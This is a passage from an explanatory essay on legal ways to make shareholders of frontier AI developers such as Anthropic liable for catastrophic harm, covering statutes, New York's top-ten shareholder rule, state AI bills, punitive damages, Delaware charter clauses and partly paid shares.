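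Amazon and Google would also have reason to sell their shares if Congress adopted unlimited liability. Their non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. If they sold to investors with less to lose, most of the $2 trillion they contribute to the calculation would disappear. A cap at market value would give them less reason to sell, because they could be sure of keeping most of their other property.

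### Harms that no owner could cover

On the assumptions above, a receiver could collect at most $5.1 trillion from Anthropic and its owners together. Even if Amazon and Google could pay everything they owed, and "everyone else" had other property worth ten times their stock, the total would be $9.4 trillion, leaving victims $6.6 trillion short of $16 trillion.

The owners would probably also have to sell that property for much less than it is worth now. By Fore's figures for national income, $16 trillion is more than half of what the United States produces in a year. Owners trying to raise trillions of dollars after a disaster of that size would all be selling shares, buildings and businesses at once, in a damaged economy.

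Friedman proposes making other frontier AI companies pay what the responsible company cannot, with riskier companies paying more. This would bring in money from companies that own no Anthropic stock and give them a reason to monitor their rivals. But at the valuations above, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth about $3.7 trillion, less than a quarter of $16 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from larger companies such as Google and Meta, and a payment that size could ruin them too.

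Liability for a harm as large as the pandemic can give owners a reason to be more careful, but it cannot repay most of the victims. It cannot deter owners from risking human extinction, because no court would be left to impose a penalty and no one would be left to receive it.

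## How the owners of AI firms could be made liable

Today, if Anthropic caused more harm than it could pay for, its shareholders would owe nothing extra unless they had done something wrong themselves. Congress or a state legislature could change this, or a developer could write the liability into its own charter. As of December 2026, no known bill or paper proposes making an AI developer's shareholders pay simply because they own its stock. The proposals so far would make companies liable, and sometimes the people who run them.

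Shareholders can owe a company's unpaid damages only if the company is liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence, and if they failed, shareholder liability would not help them.

### What a federal statute would have to specify

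The amount a federal statute could raise would depend on whom it counted as an owner. If it covered only registered shareholders, it would exclude the convertible notes Amazon holds and the clients for whom investment managers hold shares. It would also have to specify whether the company through which Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote is liable, since that company has no claim on profits.

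Congress would need to base any cap on something other than par value, such as an average market price from before the disaster.

The statute would also have to say when shareholders must pay. Ordinarily a creditor has to win a judgment against the company and fail to collect it. After a disaster with a million victims, that could take decades. A federal official could instead assess shareholders before knowing the final shortfall, as the Comptroller did with national banks. If the official expected Anthropic to fall $200 billion short, the official could seek half of that through a first assessment of $8 a share, then adjust a later one for the actual losses.

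Investors might sell before the assessment, so the statute needs a date that determines who owes it. Suppose a developer releases a model in March and the model helps someone start an epidemic in October. If the October shareholders have to pay, well-informed investors have seven months to sell. Charging the March shareholders instead puts the cost on those who owned the company when it decided to release the model. The release date is also public, so courts would not have to work out when managers first knew of the danger. But some harm may come years after a release, so the statute would need to limit how long shareholders remain liable. Other harm may come from a model that the company never released, and the statute would then need another date, such as the day the harm began.

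Finally, the statute would have to make collection practical by letting one receiver bring all the claims in one federal court and requiring brokers to bill their customers.

### What a state could do alone

Section 630 of the N.Y. Business Corporation Law already makes the ten largest shareholders of an unlisted company liable for unpaid wages for work done in the state. An employee can collect the full amount from any of them, and that shareholder can then make the others contribute in proportion to their holdings. The law identifies the ten by their holdings when the unpaid work began, so they cannot escape liability by selling their shares once the company stops paying.

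An employee must notify the shareholder in writing, usually within 180 days of finishing the work. The employee must also win a judgment against the company, fail to collect it, and then sue the shareholder within 90 days.

The rule once covered only companies formed in New York. In *Stuto v Kerber*, an employee had a judgment for $99,918.38 in unpaid wages against Wurld Media, a defunct Delaware company that had operated in Saratoga County. When she sued its largest shareholders, three of them argued that the law did not apply to a Delaware company. Mintz's *Top 10 Largest Shareholders of a Non-Publicly Traded Foreign Corporation* (2015) reports that the legislature extended the law to companies formed elsewhere, effective January 2016. According to the law firm Proskauer, the reasoning was that more companies would incorporate in New York if they could not avoid the law by incorporating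 in another state. A similar rule covers the ten largest members of a limited liability company, but the National Law Review notes that it still applies only to those formed in New York.

OpenAI is unlisted, so its largest shareholders could be liable for the unpaid wages of staff who work in New York. This rule stopped applying to Anthropic's shareholders when the company listed on Nasdaq.

A state could copy the design to make shareholders liable for harm caused by AI, including at listed companies. Charging only the largest shareholders would avoid thousands of small claims against the rest, and at Anthropic it would reach Amazon and Google, the owners best able to pay. But wage claims are small and come from people who worked for the company. Shareholders facing a bill for billions of dollars would have far more reason to contest the state's constitutional power over them, which is unsettled.

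### Bills and proposals for AI

The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), comes closest of any proposal to making owners pay. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that kills 100 people, injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A state could apply it whenever one of its residents was harmed or people there could use the model.

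The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over how it develops, trains, tests or releases models. That could cover a parent company that directs its subsidiary's AI work, and perhaps a founder who does the same. Either could have to pay the full damages out of its own assets. SpaceX, in the earlier example, could not limit its losses by keeping the AI business in a subsidiary if it directed the work itself.

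The bill expressly excludes a "passive investor", as well as lenders and board members without such authority. Amazon and Google would probably owe nothing for harm caused by Anthropic's models, because they have almost no votes and there is no sign that they direct its training. The bill also applies only to companies that have used more than a set amount of computing in a training run, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would be exempt.

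A Missouri bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would let courts hold parent companies, controlling entities or "key stakeholders" accountable for significant harm in three situations:

- someone deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little capital, to avoid paying damages
- the companies used their corporate structure to hide or deflect liability
- the parent or stakeholders directly controlled decisions about AI while using layers of companies to shield themselves

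The official summary does not define "key stakeholders". The term could cover large shareholders, but each condition involves misuse of the corporate form or direct control, so ordinary investors would face little risk of liability. The bill is mostly a broader version of veil-piercing.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses A-corps, companies through which AI agents would act. It suggests starting with limited liability and, if that proved too weak, making it easier to hold the owners liable. At the extreme, the law could make A-corps unlimited liability entities. This liability would affect the people behind particular agents, rather than investors in the company that developed the underlying model.

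A harsher proposal that has circulated online would let legislators declare a company an "unlimited liability corporation" after it has done something terrible. Victims could then take the property of its top executives and perhaps its shareholders. The U.S. Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, so courts would probably strike down a law aimed at one company's past conduct. A general rule that applied only to harm done after it passed would avoid this problem.

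Other proposals would raise more money from companies without charging their shareholders directly. Friedman's plan to charge rival developers for the shortfall works like a state guaranty fund, which charges other insurers when one becomes insolvent. If three rivals had risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would pay $100 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion of a $200 billion shortfall. Google would pay because it develops frontier AI, and its Anthropic stock would make no difference.

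Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measures reflect the scale of a company's AI work more than the care it takes, so a company that tested its models thoroughly could owe as much as one that did not. Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company has run out of money, because that company's survival might be useful for safety. The responsible company's owners might then keep their stock while other companies paid for the harm, although Friedman suggests treating the payments as loans.

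Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks, ideally through a mutual insurer that they owned together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Premiums would lower the owners' profits every year, before any disaster happened. Trout also finds that insurance works best when the law makes developers liable without proof of fault, makes them the only party liable, or both. Making them the only party liable would be hard to combine with liability for shareholders.

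### Punitive damages and the ceiling on owners' losses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who made the Noema proposal for punitive damages after near misses, explains how to calculate them in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A court would estimate the chance of the company's decision leading to a harm too large to compensate, and multiply that chance by the size of the harm.

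Weil gives the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only people now alive.

Punitive damages have to cover this $81 billion on average, so they depend on how often a smaller accident gives a court the opportunity to impose them:

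| Chance of an accident that a court can punish | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $162 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $810 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $1.62 trillion |

Anthropic is worth $1.04 trillion, so it could not pay the last of these. Weil's proposal therefore makes companies pay for risks that no court could otherwise punish, but it does not raise the maximum their owners can lose, as shareholder liability could.

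Weil notes two legal obstacles to punitive damages. Courts now award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the actual harm. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

Some developers want less liability. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The shareholders of a protected company would owe nothing under any form of extended liability.

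### Delaware's charter provision

An AI developer can make its stockholders more liable without new legislation. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and section 102(b)(6) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter make stockholders personally liable for the company's debts "to a specified extent and upon specified conditions". The charter could, for example, make stockholders liable for up to $20 per share of any damages the company cannot pay.

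Damages should count as a debt once a court has awarded them, but a careful drafter would mention them explicitly in the charter. Under the Delaware Code, a creditor can sue a stockholder for the company's debt only after winning a judgment against the company and failing to collect it. A stockholder who pays can claim the money back from the company, but the claim is worth little if the company is insolvent.

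The charter might also be able to make some stockholders liable for more than others. LegiScan's *DE SB236* (2014) records a failed Delaware bill that would have required this kind of liability to depend only on being a stockholder. Without that restriction, a developer could try to place more of the liability on stockholders who sit on its board, though a court might interpret the provision more narrowly.

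### Partly paid shares

Delaware companies can also sell shares for which investors pay only part of the price at first. British banks and insurers once did this on a large scale. Suppose a developer sells a billion shares at $50 each and collects $30 per share at first. It has $30 billion to spend and can demand another $20 billion later. The Delaware Code lets the board call for the rest when the business needs it, with at least 30 days' notice. If a shareholder does not pay, the company can sue the shareholder or sell their shares. If the company's assets cannot cover its debts, shareholders owe creditors the unpaid part of the price.

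The charter clause and partly paid shares have different limits:

| | Charter clause | Partly paid shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares covered | Potentially all | Only shares issued on these terms |
| Most a shareholder can owe | Whatever the charter specifies | The unpaid part of the price |
| When the money is due | When the company cannot pay a judgment and the charter's conditions are met | When the board calls for it or the assets fall short |
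| Time limit on creditors' claims | Unclear | Six years after the shares were issued |

The six-year limit is a serious weakness, because after 2032 creditors could not collect on shares issued in 2026. It might also apply to the charter clause, because it covers liability under section 325, which creditors use to sue stockholders. However, the limit's wording suggests that the drafters had unpaid shares in mind. A developer that wanted the liability to last would need legal advice on this point, or an amendment to the statute.

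Someone who buys partly paid shares in good faith, without knowing that money is still owed on them, is not liable for that money, though the seller remains liable. To make buyers liable too, the company must record the unpaid amount clearly on the certificates or in its books.

### Tying payment to a broken safety commitment

Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter explains clearly how the decision takes effect. Some provisions are exempt from this rule, but stockholder liability is not among them. A developer could therefore use an independent finding as the trigger:

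1. The developer signs a contract with an independent fund. It promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, and to pay the fund a fixed sum if it does not.
2. The contract and the charter name a panel to decide whether the developer kept the promise. The developer does not choose the panel's members.
3. The charter makes each share liable for a further fixed amount if the panel finds a breach and the company cannot pay what it owes.
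4. After a finding, the fund claims from the company first and then from the shareholders.

The company in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and promises to forfeit $500 billion. If it has a billion shares and its charter makes shareholders liable for another $100 per share, they can lose up to $200 billion instead of $100 billion. At the national banks' collection rate of 52 percent, they would pay $52 billion of the additional $100 billion, for a total loss of $152 billion.

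American courts might not enforce a forfeit this large, because they generally refuse to enforce a sum fixed by contract if it is out of proportion to the loss that the parties could have expected. A panel might also hesitate to make a finding that would destroy the company. Smaller forfeits would be easier to impose, but shareholder liability would be unnecessary if the company could pay them.

The finding could instead make shareholders liable for damages. If the panel found that the developer had skipped the test, and the model then hurt people, shareholders would owe the victims whatever the company could not pay, up to $100 a share. This avoids a fixed forfeit and gives investors a reason to ask whether the company is keeping its promises. But shareholders would owe nothing if the company broke a promise and no one was hurt.

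Partly paid shares are less suitable as a penalty. The board's resolution issuing the shares could make the rest of the price due on the day of a finding. But shareholders who pay $20 a share into a solvent company still own that company, which now has $20 a share more. They lose money only if the company has to pass the cash on, so it would also need to promise the cash to a fund or to victims.

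### Whether shareholders could vote the term away

A charter clause is a weak promise if shareholders can repeal it just before taking a large risk. Under the Delaware Code, an amendment normally needs a board resolution and a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' company and the trust that elects most of the board could probably together add such a clause over other shareholders' objections, and remove it the same way.

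The developer can make the liability clause harder to remove. Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote, and only that larger vote can repeal the requirement. If the charter required 90 percent of the vote, holders of just over 10 percent could block removal. A stronger version would create one special share, give it to an independent safety organisation, and require that organisation's consent to any change to the clause. The requirement would also have to cover mergers and moves to another state, or the owners could use those to remove the clause.

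Repealing the charter clause probably would not cancel existing debts, because under Delaware law changing a charter does not reduce stockholders' liability or creditors' rights. Someone injured after the repeal has a much weaker claim, even if the company released the dangerous model while the clause was in force. The charter could keep the clause in force for models released before the repeal, or delay any repeal for several years.

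It is less clear why a developer would adopt the clause, since it has no depositors to reassure. It might do so to win the trust of governments or staff, but it is more likely to adopt the clause if a government makes it a condition of a licence or a large contract.

### The cost of capital

The most obvious objection is that investors would demand higher returns, leaving developers with less money for useful work. The increase would depend on how likely investors thought a disaster was. Suppose the owner of each Anthropic share, sold at $83, could owe another $83. If investors saw a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of having to pay in full, the expected cost would be about 8 cents a share a year, adding 0.1 percentage points to the return they needed. A 1-in-100 chance would add 1 percentage point, or about $10 billion a year across the company.

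Investors who feared a large liability would want a higher return, and some worthwhile projects might go unfunded, as probably happened at the Canadian income trusts. But the rule is partly meant to make AI development more expensive when investors think a disaster is likely. The objection is stronger if investors cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, because all developers would then pay more for capital and none would gain much by being careful. Public findings by an independent panel would help investors tell them apart.

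### Development and ownership moving away

Developers might also move abroad. A statute could reduce the incentive to move by applying wherever a model causes harm or has users, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, because moving the head office would then not avoid liability. Congress could also require foreign developers to register if they want American customers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill on liability for AI developers and deployers, has a section on this. LoPucki's proposed ban on doing business in the United States would penalize owners who did not pay.

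These American rules would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no American property or customers, but they would raise its competitors' costs. This is a reason to seek agreement with other countries and to avoid setting liability so high that it drives out developers whom American courts can reach.

Even if the developers stayed, owners might sell their shares to people who cannot pay. Holding liable whoever owns the shares on the day a model is released would stop owners from escaping liability by selling after they learned of a problem, but they could still sell before the release. A company's charter could limit who may buy its shares. According to the text of Delaware's law on FindLaw, such limits bind existing shares only if their holders agree to them or vote for them. The limits would be practical for a private company with a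 few large investors, because the company could check whether each buyer has enough property or insurance. They would be much harder to apply to shares traded daily on Nasdaq.

### Harm that stops the courts from working

Human extinction would leave no court to order a payment, and Weil notes that a lesser catastrophe could also disable the legal system. Liability can influence these risks only if people have to pay before the disaster happens. Weil's punitive damages do this when a smaller accident comes first as a warning. A penalty for a broken safety commitment could work even without an accident, because a panel can find that a developer skipped a test, and the penalty can be collected while the courts are still open and the company still has money. But it would cover only dangers that someone had foreseen well enough to write a commitment about.
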